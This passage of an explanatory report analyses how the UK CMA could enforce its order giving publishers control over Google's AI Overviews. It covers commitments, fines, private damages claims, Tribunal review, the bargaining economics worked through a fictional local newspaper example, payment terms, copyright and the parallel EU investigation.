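The CMA has shown it is willing to negotiate with Google. According to Steptoe, it accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google in February 2026 on how they review and rank apps. A commitment under section 36 is stricter, because Google must comply with it for as long as it is in force and the CMA can penalise Google for failing to do so.

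For the *Courier*, a commitment would probably restore the extracts sooner than a full investigation. But after accepting it, the CMA could not announce a finding on the behaviour the commitment covered, and such a finding would make it much easier for the newspaper to claim damages. The CMA could reopen the matter if circumstances changed materially, if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that Google had broken a term, or if it suspected that Google had given it incomplete, false or misleading information. For example, it could do so if Google had blamed a software fault and internal messages later showed a deliberate policy.

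### Final enforcement orders

If the CMA finds a breach, section 31 lets it make an enforcement order to stop the breach, prevent it from happening again or address the damage it caused. The CMA may impose whatever obligations it considers appropriate for those purposes. It could make Google restore the extracts, change the software that removed them and check a sample of excluded sites every month.

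An enforcement order can therefore be much more specific than the conduct requirement. Paragraph 9 forbids penalties only in general terms, whereas an enforcement order could name the display rule that Google must remove and set a deadline. That would make a second failure much easier to prove.

Even if Google restored the extracts before the investigation ended, the CMA could still make an order to prevent a repeat or to deal with past damage. The order would remain in force until the CMA revoked it or the designation ended, subject to any transitional arrangements. If Google disobeyed the order, the CMA could fine it or go to court under section 100.

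### How large a fine could be

Section 85, *Penalties for failure to comply with competition requirements*, lets the CMA fine Google for breaching the conduct requirement itself. The CMA can also fine Google for failing, without reasonable excuse, to comply with an enforcement order, an interim order or a commitment. Section 86, *Amount of penalties under section 85*, bases the maximum fine on the worldwide turnover of Google's whole group, Alphabet.

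The CMA can add daily penalties only if Google fails to comply with one of those later orders or commitments. For the original breach, it can impose only a fixed sum. Section 88, *Amount of penalties under section 87*, sets separate limits on penalties for failing to cooperate with an investigation. The last column below uses Alphabet's 2024 revenue of £273.8 billion, as given in the CMA's designation decision.

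| Failure | Maximum fixed penalty | Maximum daily penalty | In pounds, on Alphabet's 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the conduct requirement | 10% of worldwide turnover | None | £27.4 billion |
| Breach of an enforcement order, interim order or commitment | 10% of worldwide turnover | 5% of worldwide daily turnover | £27.4 billion, plus about £37 million a day |
| Failure to meet an investigative requirement, such as a demand for information | 1% of worldwide turnover | 5% of worldwide daily turnover | £2.7 billion, plus about £37 million a day |
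| The same failure by an individual | £30,000 | £15,000 | Not linked to revenue |

Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so the current ceiling on a fixed penalty is higher, at about $40 billion.

These figures are poor guides to what Google would pay. The CMA can set any penalty it considers appropriate up to the limit, and section 91 provides for a statement of policy on penalties. The limit must be high enough to deter the most serious conduct by some of the world's largest companies, and it is the same whether Google deliberately punished every publisher that opted out or let a fault affect a few hundred websites.

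The maximum fine is also out of proportion to the money at stake under this order. It exceeds what Google earns in the UK in a year and is nearly 700 times the CMA's upper estimate of the order's annual cost to Google. Even a fine of 0.1% of Alphabet's turnover, about £274 million, would be more than twice the highest annual benefit the CMA calculated. The CMA would find it hard to justify a fine near the maximum for a first breach that Google corrected quickly.

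Daily penalties may matter more in practice, because they remove any advantage from delay. They could reach about £1.1 billion if Google ignored an enforcement order for 30 days, while restoring the *Courier*'s extracts would cost Google almost nothing by comparison.

### Claims by publishers

A fine would not compensate the *Courier*, but the newspaper could sue Google under section 101, *Rights to enforce requirements of this Part* (2024). Google owes anyone whom a breach may affect a duty to comply with a conduct requirement. Anyone who suffers loss or damage from a breach can claim damages, an injunction or another suitable remedy, subject to the usual defences in claims for breach of statutory duty.

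In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Courier* could bring the claim in the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for competition and regulatory cases. In Scotland, it could use the Court of Session, a sheriff court or the Tribunal. It could sue without waiting for the CMA to investigate, but it would then have to prove the breach with its own evidence and any documents it obtained from Google during the case.

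A CMA finding that Google had breached the order would remove most of that difficulty. Under section 102 of the Act, such a finding binds the courts and the Tribunal once it is final, meaning that the time for challenging it has passed or any challenge, including appeals, has ended. The *Courier* would then have to prove only that the breach caused its loss and how much it lost. If Google challenged the finding and then appealed, the newspaper might have to wait years before it could rely on it.

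Section 102 makes a finding of breach binding, but not a decision to close a case. The *Courier* could therefore still sue after the CMA had accepted Google's benefits defence, although a judge would probably give the CMA's reasoning considerable weight. If the CMA had instead accepted a commitment, the newspaper could also sue over a breach of that commitment.

The *Courier*'s main problem would be that its claim is small. Suppose its investigations normally receive 4,000 visits a month from ordinary search, each worth 5p. If the missing extracts cut that traffic by 45%, as in Google's 2019 research, the *Courier* would lose 1,800 visits, or £90, a month. Over a six-month CMA investigation it would lose £540, far less than the cost of suing Google.

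By the same calculation, a national publisher with 10 million such visits a month would lose £225,000 a month, or £1.35 million over six months. Private claims are therefore realistic mainly for large publishers. A small publisher would benefit more from an injunction that restored its extracts, but it would still have to pay for the case and risk paying Google's costs if it lost. For most publishers, a complaint to the CMA is the only affordable option.

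A later change to the order would not cancel an existing claim. The CMA stated in its notice imposing the order that varying or revoking it would not affect rights or obligations that had already arisen.

### Challenging the CMA in the Tribunal

Section 103 of the Act allows anyone with a sufficient interest to ask the Tribunal to review a decision the CMA has made under its digital markets powers. Google can therefore challenge the decision to impose the order, a finding of breach or an enforcement order. The Tribunal can also review a decision not to use a power, so the *Courier* could challenge a refusal to investigate its complaint.

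The Tribunal must apply the principles of judicial review. It considers whether the CMA understood its legal powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. It does not decide for itself what the best rule would have been. Henderson Chambers' *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK* (2025) points out that this review is narrower than an appeal against a CMA finding that a firm abused a dominant position, where the Tribunal can decide the case on the merits.

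The law firm Milbank's *Challenging regulatory decisions* (2025) describes the standard as giving "substantial deference" to the regulator. The Tribunal would probably accept the CMA's assumption that the order would support 0.2% of publishers' revenue if the CMA had explained it rationally, because it is a judgement about an uncertain future. But whether publishers "use" AI Overviews within the meaning of section 20(3)(d) is a question of law, which the Tribunal would decide for itself. Google would therefore have a better chance of success if it challenged the legal basis of the opt-out rather than the CMA's figures.

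The Tribunal can quash all or part of a decision and send it back to the CMA to reconsider. It could, for example, quash the controls and the ban on retaliation while leaving the duties on click data and attribution in force. With permission, either side could then appeal on a point of law to the Court of Appeal or, in Scotland, the Court of Session.

An application for review does not suspend the CMA's decision unless the Tribunal directs otherwise. If Google challenged an enforcement order in the *Courier*'s case, it would normally have to restore the extracts while the case continued. This prevents Google from delaying compliance for a year or more simply by starting proceedings.

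Google would appeal a fine by a different route from the one for challenging a finding of breach under section 103. Section 89, *Procedure and appeals etc*, applies the appeal rules in the Enterprise Act 2002, which would give Google 28 days from receiving the penalty notice to apply to the Tribunal. The Tribunal could cancel the fine or substitute a lower one, so it would examine the amount as well as the CMA's reasoning. Google could therefore get the fine reduced even if it failed to overturn the finding of breach.

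The Act leaves the deadline for a section 103 review to the Tribunal's rules. In the High Court, an applicant for judicial review normally has at most three months to apply. If the Tribunal's limit is similar, the time for challenging the order itself would have run out in early September 2026, three months before most of the duties took effect.

As of 4 August, the CMA's page on the order listed no challenge to it, although the Tribunal keeps the register of such cases. Google could also wait and challenge a later finding of breach. It might then argue that the CMA never had the power to impose the opt-out, but the CMA would reply that Google should have raised that objection when the order was published in June.

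## Whether the order helps publishers get paid

The order lets publishers withhold content, but it sets no price and does not oblige Google to negotiate, so Google could comply fully and still pay publishers nothing. The CMA accepted in January that the order would not solve all of publishers' problems. It called the order "an important precondition" for dealing with their difficulty in negotiating reasonable terms.

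### Why a power to refuse could be worth money

Before the order, publishers had little power to make Google pay for using their pages in AI Overviews, because refusing also damaged their place in ordinary search. The new control makes refusing less harmful to them. In theory, Google should then be willing to pay up to the value that a publisher's content adds to its AI answers, and the publisher should demand at least what it loses by letting Google use the content.

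The CMA based this argument largely on what publishers told it. A few said that a choice over the use of their content would strengthen their position, and one called withholding consent its main leverage. The CMA also cited an internal Google document, but removed its contents from the published version. It noted that Google already pays for some content, as in its 2024 deal with Reddit, and expected the order to encourage more deals.

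It also mentioned Australia, where a bargaining code for news businesses included duties to share data and led to voluntary agreements. The comparison is only partly apt because the Australian code also provides for compulsory arbitration if negotiations fail, which the UK order does not.

Google itself treated withdrawal as a real threat when it opposed the page-level control. It told the CMA that publishers' ability to leave gave Google every incentive to correct systematic errors in AI answers. But Google also has reason to correct errors because its users dislike them, and users have no similar interest in whether it pays publishers.

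The CMA argued that opt-outs would not harm searchers because Google's index was large enough to contain substitutes for much of the withdrawn content. But if Google can easily replace a publisher's pages, it has little reason to pay for them. The CMA also expected Google to make deals with "key publishers", which is consistent with its argument about substitutes only if a few publishers are hard to replace and most are not.

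### Two newspapers and one AI Overview

Suppose the *Eastmere Courier* has an equally good rival, the fictional *Eastmere Echo*. Each earns £1,000 a month from searches about council news that show an AI Overview. Of this, £80 comes from links inside the overview, matching the 8% share in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

If one newspaper opts out, Google writes the overview from the other's reports, and the newspaper that stays in gains its rival's £80. If both opt out, Google has no good source and shows no overview. Each newspaper then earns £1,680, because people in the experiment made about 68% more clicks to outside sites per search when they did not see the overview.

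| | *Echo* stays in | *Echo* opts out |
|---|---|---|
| ***Courier* stays in** | *Courier* £1,000; *Echo* £1,000 | *Courier* £1,080; *Echo* £920 |
| ***Courier* opts out** | *Courier* £920; *Echo* £1,080 | *Courier* £1,680; *Echo* £1,680 |

The *Courier*'s best choice depends on what the *Echo* does. If the *Echo* stays in, opting out costs the *Courier* £80 a month. If the *Echo* opts out, doing the same raises the *Courier*'s monthly income from £1,080 to £1,680. Both newspapers would earn more if both opted out, but neither wants to go first. Google's control includes every site by default, so they start at £1,000 each and may well stay there.

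Now suppose both have somehow left and Google wants the overview back. It could pay the *Echo* a little over £600 a month to return, which would cover the difference between the £1,680 it earns outside and the £1,080 it would earn inside. The *Courier* would then earn only £920 outside, so it would return without payment. Each newspaper therefore has a reason to sign before the other, and Google could probably pay much less than £600.

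If only the *Courier* has the story, however, it can remove the overview by itself. Withdrawing its investigation raises its income from £1,000 to £1,680, so Google would have to pay it more than £680 a month to keep the investigation in the overview. If Google thought the overview was worth less than that, the *Courier* would receive no payment but would keep the extra clicks. This advantage may not last long, because the *Echo* can publish its own account of the same facts.

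Most subjects have far more than two sources, so nearly all the sources on a subject would have to opt out before Google ran short of material. The CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR Roundtable* (2026) summarises a meeting in February with 43 businesses, 10 trade associations and an academic institution. One participant said that Google could simply replace a publisher that opted out with one of that publisher's competitors.

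Publishers could try to opt out together, but an agreement between competitors to withhold content might break competition law. A group that owns many newspapers can withdraw them all without such an agreement. The opt-out is therefore likely to help large groups and publishers of distinctive material more than a typical local newspaper.

### Whether publishers can afford to leave

The example assumes that links inside the overview bring in only 8% of the *Courier*'s income from these searches. If AI features took up more of the page and that share rose to 40%, opting out alone would cost the newspaper £400 a month instead of £80. At the CMA roundtable, a few publishers warned that using the control could eventually amount to leaving general search. They wanted the CMA to stop Google from bundling AI features into Search.

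The CMA replied that it was not trying to prevent Google from innovating, and that publishers had told it traditional search was still an important source of traffic. That answers the objection for now, but Google is changing Search quickly. In May 2026 it decided to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single experience (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). In its final decision, the CMA acknowledged publishers' concerns about Google's recent changes and said it would monitor whether they could secure fair payment.

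### Opt-in consent and compulsory licences

DMG Media wanted an opt-in instead of an opt-out, and compared it to the consent publishers seek from users under data protection law. Other respondents argued that publishers had let Google crawl their sites only so it could display and link to them in search results.

Whether publishers have to opt in or opt out could considerably affect what they are paid. Under an opt-in rule, the *Courier* and the *Echo* would both start outside the overview, earning £1,680 each. Neither would gain by joining alone, so Google would have to offer one of them more than £600 a month. With many publishers the effect would be weaker, because some would probably join for free to attract readers. Still, Google would have to persuade publishers to join, whereas now it benefits if they do nothing.

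The CMA did not dispute this economic argument. It said it was not proposing to decide whether Google should offer an opt-in or an opt-out, because the government was consulting on that question. Google could therefore comply with the order by asking for consent first, but it has little commercial reason to do so.

The CMA's final decision summarises a response from Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who expected an opt-out to be ineffective and proposed compulsory licensing. They argued that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined publishers' right under the EU's copyright directive to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee.

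The EU experience is a warning, but the UK order differs by letting a publisher refuse AI uses and keep its ordinary listing, which makes refusing less risky. Google can still use a rival's content instead. Compulsory licensing would avoid that problem because Google would have to pay whichever publisher it used, but someone would have to set the price. The CMA considered the order effective without such a scheme.

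### A requirement to offer fair and reasonable terms

The CMA could address payment more directly by requiring Google to trade on fair and reasonable terms, a permitted type of requirement that the CMA did not use for the order. Such a requirement could make Google negotiate with publishers and offer them reasonable payment.

The hardest part would be deciding what price is fair. Suppose an overview based on the *Courier*'s exclusive investigation is worth £1,500 a month to Google. The newspaper needs at least £680 a month to stay in, so any price between those figures would leave both better off. The Act's wording does not specify which price in that range is fair.

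The *Courier* might accept a very low price for its council news, partly because Google is powerful and partly because the *Echo* offers much the same material. Google could reasonably argue that replaceable content would be cheap even in a competitive market. The CMA would have to separate the effect of Google's market power from the effect of competition between publishers, which it does not attempt in its published reasoning on the order.

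The Act also provides a "final offer mechanism" for disputes about payment under such a requirement. Google and the publisher would each submit the payment terms they considered fair and reasonable, and the CMA would have to choose one of the two offers.

This rule gives both sides a reason to be moderate. If the *Courier* asked for £1,400 a month for the investigation, Google offered £900, and the CMA thought about £1,000 was right, the CMA would probably choose Google's offer. The newspaper would have done better to ask for £1,050.

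The CMA can use the mechanism only if Google has breached its obligations by failing to agree fair and reasonable payment terms, and only if the CMA's other powers could not deal with the breach satisfactorily within a reasonable time. The CMA would therefore make an ordinary enforcement order first. The present order does not require fair payment terms, so a breach of it could not lead to the mechanism.

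The mechanism could still influence negotiations long before the CMA used it. If Google expected the CMA to use it, Google might prefer to settle with publishers on terms it had helped to write. But Google has little reason to expect that while the CMA has not even proposed a requirement on fair terms.

### When the CMA might act on payment

The CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), a blog post published with the January proposals, announced that the CMA would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures. It would then decide whether to do more to ensure that publishers received fair and reasonable terms. At the roundtable, the CMA explained that the 12 months would start when it imposed the order, which means the wait lasts until 3 June 2027.

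The News Media Association objected that delay risked leaving the imbalance in bargaining power unresolved. Impress and the Independent Media Association called the decision "not only disappointing but dangerous", and said that some publishers depended on search for up to 90% of their traffic. The CMA said that DMG Media and the consumer group Which? had asked it to speed up its work on fair terms.

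The CMA has a reasonable legal argument for waiting. A conduct requirement must be no more onerous than necessary, and the CMA could justify a payment rule more easily if it had evidence that the opt-out had failed to produce fair deals. But Google's main duties were not yet in force for six of the 12 months. By June 2027 publishers will have had the page-level control for only three months, and Google's first report on a full six months of compliance is not due until July.

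A decision in June would therefore rely on limited evidence, but a later one would keep publishers waiting longer. The present order took about ten months from the draft to the start of most duties. At that pace, a payment rule that the CMA proposed in June 2027 would take effect around April 2028.

In the final decision, the CMA promised that "if needed" it would "bring forward work on further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value". "Bring forward" could mean acting before June 2027 or making a proposal when the time comes. The CMA did not explain what evidence would show that further measures were needed.

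The CMA plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers as a sign that Google has more reason to pay. The number of deals would be a poor measure by itself, because Google could sign contracts with a dozen national publishers and pay local newspapers nothing, which is roughly the outcome in the example. The CMA would also need to know the prices and which publishers had asked for a deal and failed to get one.

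The CMA did not mention payment in its August 2026 summary for publishers, and its September consultation concerned how people choose a search service.

### Why the order is separate from copyright law

Copyright could affect payment more than the order does, because it determines whether an AI developer needs permission to use a publisher's work. The CMA still treats the order as independent of copyright policy, because Google's position in search would raise the same concerns whatever rights publishers had in their content.

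The order therefore does not settle whether Google's use of an article is lawful. A publisher does not sell Google a copyright licence merely by leaving its pages in AI Overviews, and it could presumably still bring a copyright claim.

UK policy on AI and copyright was unsettled when the CMA imposed the order. On 3 June 2026 the CMA described the government's work on creators' control over their content as "separate and ongoing". The outcome could change the order's value to publishers in several ways:

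- **If developers must obtain a licence before using content,** publishers would gain a stronger bargaining position than the order gives them, and could use it against every AI firm.
- **If developers may use content unless its owner refuses,** the law would resemble the order, although publishers might have to express their refusal in a different technical form.
- **If developers may use content even when its owner objects,** the order would still make Google respect publishers' choices, but its rivals would be free to ignore them.

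In a paper summarised in CREATe's *New working paper* (2026), Magali Eben, a competition lawyer at the University of Glasgow, asks whether competition authorities are reshaping negotiations "in the shadow of copyright" without fully accounting for the rights that publishers will eventually have. The concern is justified, because the price a publisher can obtain depends on what Google is allowed to do if the two fail to agree. For example, the CMA lets Google acquire withheld content from legally compiled open datasets, so copyright law could determine how much a publisher's refusal to allow training is worth.

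Eben also questions whether competition law can solve a structural problem in funding online content and news. The order could at best recover income that publishers lose because of Google's market power, not advertising revenue that moved elsewhere for other reasons.

### Whether the order is unfair to Google

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the CMA that it risked creating two tiers of obligations, with Google needing publishers' effective consent for grounding while other AI developers had to follow only general copyright law. Google argued that parts of the draft could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". It was particularly concerned that it might have to publish exhaustive information about how it trained and grounded its AI.

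The CMA replied that the order addressed problems arising from Google's strategic market status. This answer is strong in law, since the Act exists to let the CMA set rules for particular powerful firms. It is also fairly strong in practice, because a newspaper can block OpenAI's training crawler without losing its place in Google's results, but before the order it could not refuse Google's AI Overviews on similar terms.

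Publishers seem to treat Google differently from other AI firms. The CMA cited an internal Google document showing that publishers opted out through Google-Extended less often than they opted out of similar crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot. A few publishers said they had not opted out, partly because they were unsure how Google-Extended worked.

Google's objection is stronger on enforcement. The CMA can fine Google for ignoring a publisher's choice, but if a rival ignores a block in robots.txt, the publisher may have to rely on copyright or contract law. Google could also pay for content that a less scrupulous competitor took for free. But this is a reason to protect publishers against other AI firms as well, which the CMA cannot do through a requirement on Google.

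### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission is examining Google's use of publishers' content under ordinary competition law. It opened the case in December 2025, before the CMA published its draft order. Unlike the CMA, it has to prove that Google abused a dominant position. If it succeeds, it can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

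Google's new control has become part of that case. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August. According to Stanciuc, who cites Reuters, the Commission asked about their plans for the control, what might persuade them to leave Google's AI features, and what they thought of Google's move to merge AI Overviews with AI Mode. These questions concern the main weakness in the CMA's bargaining argument. If most publishers answered that they could not afford to leave unless their competitors left too, the Commission would have reason to doubt that an opt-out was enough.

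The investigation was still open at the end of October, when Rijo reported that five French publisher groups had added evidence from Google's launch in France on 22 July. The CMA has therefore given publishers an enforceable right sooner than the Commission. But a Commission finding of abuse could help publishers claim compensation for past conduct. The UK order does not address past conduct because its duties apply only from the dates they came into force.

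Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a French press trade association asked France's competition authority in August to force Google to pay for AI Overviews. The request followed a July ruling against Meta. If the authority agreed, it would have to address how much Google should pay and to whom, a question the CMA has postponed.
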